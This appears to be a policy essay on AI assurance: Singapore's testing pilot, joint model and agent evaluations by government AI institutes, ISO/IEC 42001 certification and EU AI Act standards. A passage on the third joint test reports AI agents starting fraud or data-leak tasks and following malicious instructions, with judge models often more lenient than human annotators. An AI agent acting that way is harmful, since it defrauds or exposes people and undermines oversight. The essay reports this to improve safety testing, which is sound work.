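Singapore instead let testers work out their methods case by case and then looked for what those methods had in common. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, across ten industries and nine countries or territories, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Twelve of the 17 applications were for an organisation's own staff, and twelve kept a human in the loop. The foundation required that the application be live or being prepared for launch, that the tester come from outside the organisation, and that the test cover the whole application, not only the language model inside it. The pilot did not check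 whether companies followed proper processes, so it covered roughly what the Carnegie Mellon trial missed.

Two of the cases show how the task determined the test. Changi General Hospital summarises medical reports with an application that, according to BioSpectrum Asia, supports the analysis of colonoscopies. The testing firm Softserve tested it with historical data. Another tester, Verify AI, examined a chatbot that answers questions about road safety by looking up passages in a source document. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Verify AI had a language model write representative questions from that document. Both firms needed test data made for one application, but the errors to test for were different: a summary can omit a finding that was in the report, while this kind of chatbot can give an answer that its source does not support. Historical data also includes any unusual cases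 among the hospital's real patients, whereas questions written from a document are likely to be answerable from it. Most participants had little historical data, so the difference between the tests partly reflects what data was available rather than what would have been ideal.

The consequences of an error also differed. The foundation gives the example that invented content may be far less acceptable in a healthcare application than in an employee helpdesk, which is a practical case of the previous section's argument about pass marks. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except for content safety in public-facing applications, perhaps because abusive or dangerous text is much the same whoever runs the chatbot. A shared test seems most workable for risks of that kind, which depend least on the application.

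The participants did not think all of their differences were justified. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, some of them ask for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX wants common ways to assess accuracy and safety so that buyers can compare results from different vendors, and Miguel Fernandes of Resaro AI suggests formally accrediting testers and their approaches. The problem they describe is real, though both firms sell tests and would benefit from official recognition. Its size is unknown, because a pilot that pairs deployers with testers cannot measure how often two testers would disagree.

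IMDA drew on the pilot for a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines for testing such applications. The kit began with four risks: hallucination (invented content), undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The pilot's matching of deployers with testers has continued since 7 July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) gives a longer list of the kit's risks, adding harm to people's health or safety, too little human supervision, and failure to comply with regulations or similar rules. These criteria are common but fairly flexible. Compliance, for example, means different things in a bank and a hospital. The list also has no separate heading for fairness.

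A test in the sandbox lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, but it does not grant regulatory approval. Applications are eligible only if they add something new to what the foundation and IMDA already know. This rule will produce a wide range of cases, but it gives nobody a reason to test the same application twice and see whether the results are consistent.

### The same test in several institutes

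Government AI institutes have done this with models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and the European Union. Its joint tests are evaluations, not full audits, but any flaw in a test score carries over into an audit that relies on it.

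For the first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all ran the open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
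| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Prompt for reading comprehension | Basic instructions, four worked examples | Basic instructions, no examples | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On the mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. Their first results still differed by more than five percentage points. After sharing code and logs, the teams traced the gap to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. The correction lowered the model's measured error rate in Singapore from 10.1 per cent to 3.8 per cent. If the pass mark had been 95 per cent, the model would have failed in Singapore and passed in the United States on the first results.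 The difference was an inconsistency that no team had wanted and all were glad to remove.

The reading test includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. The F1 score combines precision (how much of what the model gives is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gives). The institutes deliberately varied their prompts to see how much the prompt mattered, and the American team spent extra time tuning its own. The American score therefore suits readers who want to know what the model can do at its best, while the other two suit readers who will give it plain instructions. Using different prompts is appropriate for these purposes, provided that each institute reports its prompt. Otherwise, a reader could not tell whether the 9.4-point gap between the American and British scores came from the prompts or from another programming error.

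In the second joint test, in 2025, members examined whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers nine languages besides English and includes guidelines for translating the prompts and annotating the answers. For the third test, members used two language models as judges instead of one, and they left the judges' verdicts off the sheets where human annotators recorded their own, so that the annotators would not simply copy them.

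The third test covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, which the members ran in English and eight other languages. Human annotators and judge models decided whether each agent had behaved safely. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. For example, when some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators failed them for having started, while some judges passed them because they had not finished. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data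 to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. An agreed rule for each such case would remove much of this inconsistency, but someone would first have to choose the rule.

Even tests with the same tasks and the same pass rule can measure different things. One agent passed the tests on leaks 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which studied the Farsi results, found many more failed attempts to use tools and suspects that the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve in the language. An auditor who compared only the pass rates would wrongly conclude that the agent was safer in Farsi.

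Another part of the exercise complicates the 2024 lesson that small differences in method can have large effects. The British, Australian and European teams had two open models attempt cybersecurity tasks and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text it could produce hardly helped. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success and left the other's almost unchanged. (The detailed results suggest that the summary of findings in Seah and colleagues swaps the two models.) The exercise covered only two models and had wide margins of error, so it cannot show which settings are safe to ignore in general. It does suggest that testers should try a few settings on each new model before agreeing to fix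 one for everybody.

Using the same set-up everywhere would not have removed its faults. A search of the logs found signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. If every institute had used that task unchanged, their results might have agreed closely but still understated what the models could do.

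The network turned these lessons into common guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers always to score answers with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on their goal. Testers who want to know the most that a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to it, because a model may do badly on an unsuitable prompt even if it is capable of the task. They should record each change and its effect. The choice of measure also depends on the use. A company choosing hiring software will favour high recall if it wants to miss no strong candidate, or high precision if it wants to keep out weak ones.

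This division fits the 2024 results fairly well. Differences in how answers were extracted fall under scoring, where the guidance allows no variation, while differences in the reading prompts were legitimate choices. The length limits fit less well. They affect how the model produces its answers, so the guidance allows them to vary, but the limits used in 2024 served no purpose. Under the guidance, testers should also check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, which is a sensible precaution after the disagreements in the third test.

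The guidance covers only existing automated tests of language models, mostly tests of their capabilities. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps its users. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no pass marks. It leaves most of the special problems of agents to other documents, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next round of guidance will pay particular attention to these problems.

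## ISO/IEC 42001: one management standard for every organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is the broadest existing attempt at a common standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, published it in December 2023 under the title *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. It applies to any organisation, whatever its size or type, that provides or uses products or services involving AI. As a management-system standard, it governs how an organisation runs its processes, not how well its products perform. An organisation can follow it without certification, or pay an outside certifier to audit those processes and issue a certificate.

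### From scope to review

An organisation first works out what its AI systems are for, what its own role is (such as developer, supplier or user) and whose requirements it has to consider. It then sets the scope of the management system, which may leave out parts of its business. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a certificate that covered four named AI services. It gave customers no information about other AWS services. Top managers also adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, including reporting to them on how the management system is working.

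The organisation next sets its risk criteria, the rules by which it separates acceptable from unacceptable risks. For each risk, staff estimate the possible consequences for the organisation, for individuals and for society, judge the likelihood where they can, and compare the result with the criteria. ISO/IEC requires a process that can give consistent and comparable results when staff repeat it.

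The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment, which covers effects on people inside and outside the organisation and on society, but not on the business. It considers a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse in the place where people will use it. The organisation must use the results in its risk assessment, and it decides who else may see the results. A companion document, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on impact assessments, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that nobody can obtain a certificate for following it.

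Staff then choose controls, which are measures that limit a risk, such as having a person review every rejection. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains in a blog post for the group Women in CyberSecurity. Not all of them are compulsory. The organisation decides which controls its risks require, checks the annex for any it has missed, and adds its own where the annex falls short. It then writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Management must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

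Once the controls are running, the organisation audits itself, using its own staff or outsiders acting on its behalf. Top managers review the results. Staff look for the cause of each *nonconformity* (a failure to meet a requirement) and try to stop it happening again.

### How one text fits a bank and a hospital

None of these steps includes a threshold. A bank might reject a lending model whose refusals it cannot explain, while a hospital might worry far more about a scan reader that misses tumours. Both must write risk criteria, and an auditor can check that they have, but the standard does not supply any. According to its introduction, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Another annex suggests objectives, including privacy, robustness, safety, security and transparency, according to the contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023).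 That annex is informative, so an organisation may ignore it.

The organisation is not entirely free, because its policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, including laws. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) concludes that the definition of unacceptable risk comes from context, contract or, in the EU, legislation. Where no law or contract sets a limit, the organisation sets its own and gives its reasons. This resembles the earlier idea of requiring reasons instead of thresholds, except that here the audited organisation supplies most of the reasons.

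A stricter standard would have been hard to write. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications for ways of scoring the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group. It found well-developed numerical measures for fairness but much less for the other six. Drafters who wanted a measure for every goal would have had to invent many of them and choose between conflicting measures of fairness.

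### Rules for the certifiers

If organisations supply so much of the content, much depends on who checks it. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, published in July 2025, adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems of any kind. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not perform their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". These rules prohibit the conflict of interest that Desai warned about.

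Each auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. Auditors must also have recent experience of auditing management systems under supervision. The AI experience can therefore be brief, and it need not include building or testing models. Every member of the team must know the basic terms, technologies and risks of the client's business sector, so the team changes with the client even though the auditing rules stay the same.

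An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses whether a certifier is competent and impartial, and can use ISO/IEC 42006 as its criteria. It can also act against a certifier that accepts weak justifications. Certifiers can work without accreditation, so a buyer should look for it on the certificate. Even with accreditation, the client still picks and pays the certifier, as polluting factories in Gujarat did with their auditors before the experiment there.

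### One audit, two tools

Marlow, an invented company, sells one tool that ranks job applicants and another that labels patients' messages to a clinic as urgent or routine. It wants one certificate for both. Its own staff made the choices below.

| | Hiring tool | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | It puts forward too few women | It labels an urgent message routine |
| Limit that Marlow chose | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 | At most 10% of urgent messages missed |
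| Main control | A bias test before each release | A nurse rereads a sample of routine messages every week |
| Latest figure in Marlow's records | 0.86 | 7% |

The certifier chooses auditors who know something about both recruitment and healthcare, and works out how many days they need. It asks whether Marlow will have to withhold any information, and Marlow answers that patients' messages are confidential. The certifier decides that copies without names are enough. Otherwise, the audit could not have gone ahead until the two sides had arranged access.

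In the first stage, the auditors read Marlow's documents. The statement of applicability excludes the control on suppliers because Marlow builds its own models. The auditors notice that the triage tool uses another firm's software to transcribe voice messages, so the exclusion is not justified. Marlow has to add the control and find out how often that software makes transcription errors.

In the second stage, the auditors interview staff and check whether the company does what it has written down. They pick three releases of the hiring tool and ask for the records of each. Nobody ran the bias test for one of them. Marlow traces the omission to a rushed deadline and changes its release software so that it blocks untested versions. The auditors accept the correction. A colleague who took no part in the audit then reviews their report before the certifier grants the certificate. Certificates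 are typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

SAP (2025), a German software company, displays a certificate confirming that its management system meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate gives the scope, the version of the statement of applicability, the dates and little else. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, so Marlow may not label the triage tool as certified.

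A clinic can learn from Marlow's certificate that competent outside auditors found a working process. The company had identified risks, set limits and chosen controls, and in the records the auditors sampled, it had mostly followed its own rules or corrected any lapses. The certificate does not show how many urgent messages the tool misses. The auditors saw the 7 per cent miss rate in Marlow's records, but they did not run any messages through the tool, and the standard did not require them to. That rate may not hold for the clinic, because Marlow may have measured it on messages from fluent English speakers, and half of the clinic's patients write in a second language.

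An employer is in much the same position. Marlow chose to compare selection rates for men and women. An auditor can ask why, but does not have to check whether the tool wrongly rejects well-qualified women more often than well-qualified men, or how it treats older applicants.

A competitor could hold an identical certificate after setting its limit for missed urgent messages at 25 per cent and recording a rate of 20 per cent. Its tool would miss 200 out of 1,000 urgent messages, compared with 70 for Marlow's. The auditors could object if the competitor's own impact assessment made such a limit look reckless, but the standard sets no maximum for them to apply. Marlow could also exceed its own limit for a time and keep its certificate, provided that it recorded the breach and dealt with it properly.

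### Uptake and evidence of effects

A reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to find. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces ISO's certificate counts for 16 management-system standards, including 1,474,118 for quality management (ISO 9001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001), but none for ISO/IEC 42001. Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), a Malaysian technology company's press release about its own certificate, puts the number of certified organisations worldwide at fewer than 400. The press release gives no source, and a low number makes the company's achievement look rarer.

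The known certificate holders are varied. Besides AWS and SAP, they include the accounting and consulting firm KPMG Canada and Suprema, which makes biometric devices for controlling access to buildings. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports the certification of Dynascale, whose workforce software serves hotels, shops, banks, builders and shipping companies. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, which obliged the national standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt it by September and withdraw any conflicting standard. Conforming to the standard still does not show that a system complies with the EU's AI Act, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out. A separate European standard, EN 18286, covers quality management under the Act.

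No published study appears to have tested whether certification makes AI systems fairer, safer or more accurate. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, cites several early papers on the standard, but the benefits it reports from them are to the organisation, such as better ethical governance practices. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how a British supply-chain company, TVS SCS UK, put the standard into practice and chose metrics for monitoring its AI assistant, but does not compare the company with one that did not adopt the standard. Such a comparison could mislead, because companies that were already careful are probably more likely to apply for a certificate. Researchers would do better to measure the same tools before and after certification, alongside similar tools from companies that had not yet applied.

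### Certified process, unmeasured product

Until there is such a study, the defence of the standard has to rest on what the audits can catch. An afternoon spent testing Marlow's tools would not have revealed the skipped bias test or the unchecked supplier. A test result also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, but a rule that staff must test every release still applies. The standard therefore sets a minimum, and a company that cannot name the person responsible for its AI, or list the harms it expects, should not get a certificate.

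ISO/IEC 42001 also has a cost advantage because it shares its clause structure with the standards for quality and information security. TVS SCS UK could build on procedures it already had, and Dynascale obtained its AI and information-security certificates through one combined audit. This partly answers the complaint about duplicate audits. Another reason to seek certification, according to KPMG Canada (2026), is that boards and regulators increasingly ask who is accountable for AI and whether the right controls are in place. KPMG's enthusiasm is partly commercial, since it also hopes to pass on what it learned to clients.

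The main criticism is that a control can exist, and run on schedule, without working. The standard's own definition includes the caveat that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Marlow's bias test could satisfy an auditor and still miss some kinds of bias. According to *CEDAR-42001* (2026), the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* that Suprema's certificate covers the AI in its door-access devices. But a buyer also needs to know how often a device admits the wrong person.

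Some certificate holders encourage buyers to forget this. G-P (2026), which sells employment services, presents its certificate as reinforcing its lead in responsible AI-driven hiring. Aventra Group goes further, promising that clients can "entirely bypass" their own lengthy reviews of its software. A clinic that did this with Marlow would skip perhaps the only review in which anyone outside the company asks how many urgent messages the tool misses. The criticism is right about the product, but it applies more to such uses of the certificate than to the standard, which does not guarantee any error rate.

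The two kinds of assessment can also be combined. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product-certification scheme to accept the management certificate as part of its evidence, so nobody has to audit the same processes twice. For the product assessment, assessors could use a guide such as the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which covers the technical properties of one system at a time. Marlow would then need one management audit and two product audits, with different measures and pass marks for the hiring and triage tools.

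## The EU AI Act: common standards across sectors

Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation sets its own limits, but the European Union's AI Act sets common criteria by law for every AI system it classes as high-risk, whether the system sorts job applications or helps a surgical robot. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) do not have to meet these criteria until December 2027 at the earliest. The criteria are short and general, and two private organisations are writing the technical detail. By late October 2026, only one of their standards had legal force under the Act.

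### How a standard gets legal force

According to the European Commission, EU product laws have since 1985 set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. The instructions for use must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

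The European Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, whose members are national standards bodies. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, lists the ten areas in the request for AI: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record-keeping through logs, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Most of these concern the AI system, while quality management concerns the provider's organisation and conformity assessment concerns the audit itself. Fairness has no standard of its own, and the Act deals with bias mainly through its requirements on data.

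Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts in a joint committee called JTC 21. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

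A provider may prove compliance without following the standard, but that is harder. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that without standards every provider would have to invent its own proof, and every assessor would have to judge evidence that is hard to compare across providers. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to provisions of the Act, so a provider that follows a standard on logging gains no presumption about accuracy.

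The provider then carries out a conformity assessment. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, it assesses its own system, which amounts to an internal audit. Many regulated products instead need a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. A provider of a biometric system may assess it internally if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise it must use a notified body. A missing standard can therefore change who does the audit as well as what the auditor checks.

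### Where sector law comes back in

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first applies if the system is a product covered by one of the sector laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Medical devices are the main example here. The second applies if the system's use is on a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

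For medical devices and several other kinds of product, the AI Act applies alongside the sector law. For another group, including cars, aircraft and trains, most of the Act does not apply directly, but the sector laws will in time incorporate corresponding requirements. Manufacturers in both groups will therefore face common criteria, whether these are set out in two laws or one.

Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that several business organisations warned on 12 March 2026 of overlapping and potentially conflicting duties. They asked legislators to go further and put the AI requirements for regulated products into the sector laws. European doctors' representatives worried instead that revising laws such as the one on medical devices could stop the AI Act's safeguards from applying.

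The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 partly adopts the businesses' position. The Commission may limit an AI Act requirement for products covered by a sector law that protects people at least as well as that requirement does. It must name the products and the requirement, and it may not lower the level of protection. The criteria will remain common in substance if the Commission applies this test strictly, but if it applies the test loosely, different parts of the Act could apply to different kinds of product.

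The regulation also makes several smaller changes for products:

- It narrows the definition of a safety component. Software that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety does not count.
- Manufacturers can include the AI Act's quality-management requirements in the system that they already run under sector law.
- Being high-risk does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the sector law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead, they can still do so.
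- A system that falls under both a sector law and the list of high-risk uses follows the sector law's assessment procedure.
- Notified bodies that already work under a sector law may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

That last permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the AI rules for these products apply, so a body that wants to keep doing the work will also need designation under the AI Act. New applicants for designation can use a single application where the sector law provides for one. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the regulation also amends the EU's laws on machinery and civil aviation.

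Most of these changes reduce duplicate work without changing the criteria. The regulation also requires the Commission to request new standards for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and a sector law. The new standards must build on the harmonised standards for both laws, so the drafters cannot start from scratch for each industry.

### One accuracy requirement, two tools

The example of Marlow, the invented company, shows how much a common text can settle. Its hiring tool is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose that its other tool, which sorts patients' messages, counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment. The Act would then require both tools to be "appropriately" accurate.

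Bisconti and Galisai argue that a horizontal standard, one that applies across sectors, can define types of test, the steps a provider must follow and the form of the evidence, but cannot set thresholds that make sense everywhere. They would leave thresholds to *profiles*, which are supplements for particular sectors or uses. A profile would refer to the general tests instead of replacing them and add its own targets.

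Even without setting a threshold, the general part could improve Marlow's evidence that the triage tool's miss rate of 7 per cent is below the company's own limit of 10 per cent. If the test contained 100 urgent messages, 7 misses give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 14 per cent, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. With 70 misses in 1,000 urgent messages, the interval narrows to about 6 to 9 per cent. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require such intervals for measures that matter to safety. A standard could go further and require the whole interval to lie below the company's limit, without specifying what that limit should be.

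Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a clinical profile could set a minimum *sensitivity* (the share of urgent messages that the tool flags) and *specificity* (the share of routine messages that it does not flag) for a stated range of *prevalence* (the share of all messages that are urgent). Prevalence matters because it affects the share of alarms that are correct. With a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, 1,000 messages would produce 93 correct alarms and 90 false ones in a clinic where 10 per cent of messages are urgent. In a clinic where only 2 per cent are urgent, they would produce about 19 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Nurses there might stop trusting the tool, because about five in six alarms would be false.

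The hiring tool raises a more basic problem, because it is unclear what a correct answer is. Marlow could count how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but recruiters make mistakes and have biases. It could check how well the people hired later performed, but it would never find out how the rejected applicants would have done. A healthcare profile could draw on that sector's established ways of assessing new technology. Recruitment has far fewer such methods, and Bisconti and Galisai do not mention it as a candidate for a profile.

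| | Triage tool | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions | The same |
| What a common standard can fix | How to document the test data, report uncertainty and measure variation between runs | The same |
| What it leaves open | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence at which they apply | What counts as a correct ranking, and how many errors are acceptable |
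| Who could fill the gap | The authors of a clinical profile | Marlow, unless a regulator or standards body does it |
| Who assesses the result | A notified body | Marlow |

The arrangement is clearly weaker for the hiring tool. Marlow would decide what accuracy means, set the acceptable level and then judge whether the tool had met it. A national authority could still investigate, starting from the declared metrics, but it would probably do so only after the tool was in use.

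Standards can also cover a task instead of a sector. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) mentions work on two technical reports about accuracy, one for computer vision and one for language tasks. Both of Marlow's tools process text, so the language report might give them common measures of accuracy without setting a common pass mark. The paper also notes that EU standards typically avoid hard normative questions. One such question is how many missed emergencies are acceptable.

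People disagree about how many sector standards there should be. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, favours a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector provisions "only when strictly necessary". Bisconti and Galisai expect profiles for healthcare, driving, banking, education and other sectors. The Joint Research Centre's preference seems workable for data logs or documentation, but accuracy would need sector provisions so often that they would be closer to the rule than the exception. Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that profiles also carry a risk, because a sector regulator and an AI regulator may each assume that the other is checking something. They describe profiles only in outline, so nobody can yet tell how much work it would take to write one.

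### Three missed years

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with the standards' structure, scope and consistency with each other. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. The Commission updated its request in June and extended the deadline to August 2025, but the two bodies missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised on 21 October 2026.

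At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up work on the standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The aim was to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. When a standard skips the vote, the drafters leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version, so the first version could gain legal force with faults that somebody has already pointed out.

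Companies also need time to implement a standard after it is published. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, reports that implementing a single standard realistically takes 6 to 12 months. At the time, the authors expected most standards to appear in late 2025 or early 2026 and the high-risk rules to start in August 2026, a schedule they considered unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. The estimate is plausible, but it comes from people with a stake in the result. The interviewees would have to do the work, and the German AI Association, an industry body, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, backed the study. The sample also does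 not fully match the Act's scope, since the Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military use.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. They would apply 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, with a final date in case they never were. The computer industry's association, CCIA Europe, preferred fixed dates. Consumer groups objected to the delay itself, which leaves people without the new protections for longer.

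Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed some of the Act's rules, and its preamble cites the late standards as a reason. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The Parliament's timeline lists both dates without conditions, so providers should not count on another extension if standards are late again.

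The first of the requested standards, EN 18286:2026, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, sets requirements for how providers organise their work on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it is not specific to any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. It now gives a presumption of conformity, but only for the Act's quality-management requirements. The Commission had refused to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose because that standard has a different concept of risk and a different overall objective. As of 21 October, the other requested standards were still in development.

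EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If another standard were adopted on the last day of 2026 and took as long, it would be cited in early April 2027, eight months before the deadline for hiring tools. By the estimate from the 23 interviews, a quick company could implement a standard in that time but a slow one could not, and most providers would have several to implement at once. They could start from the published text before the citation, but the Commission might ask for changes.

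### The dispute over authorship

Harmonised standards have legal effects, so people outside the committee want to know who writes them. On 16 July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the public should be able to see the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

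In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had no official statistics on whom the members of JTC 21 represent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the campaign group had asked for the information that would settle the matter. A headcount is also little guide to who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting.

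The Commission made a better argument when it described what outside groups do on the committee. A small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for these organisations' work on standards. Companies also have knowledge that the drafters need. But the Commission admits that the outside groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

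The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made a public announcement on 27 November. Her suggestions are not binding, and the drafting will be well advanced before they can have much effect.

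Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that the Commission should take charge of standards that provoke serious political disagreement and issue them as "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

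The case for public authorship is strongest where a standard contains a value judgement, such as a maximum rate of missed emergencies, and weaker where it sets the format of a log. But leaving value judgements out of a standard does not let the public make them. For the hiring tool, Marlow would make them, and it is as private as any standards body and much less open to comment.

### Slow or infeasible?

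The delay is partly due to the committee starting work while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and to its need for agreement among many experts. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among hundreds of them about working methods, participation and governance. A better-run process might have finished sooner, so these problems count against the process more than against the idea of common standards.

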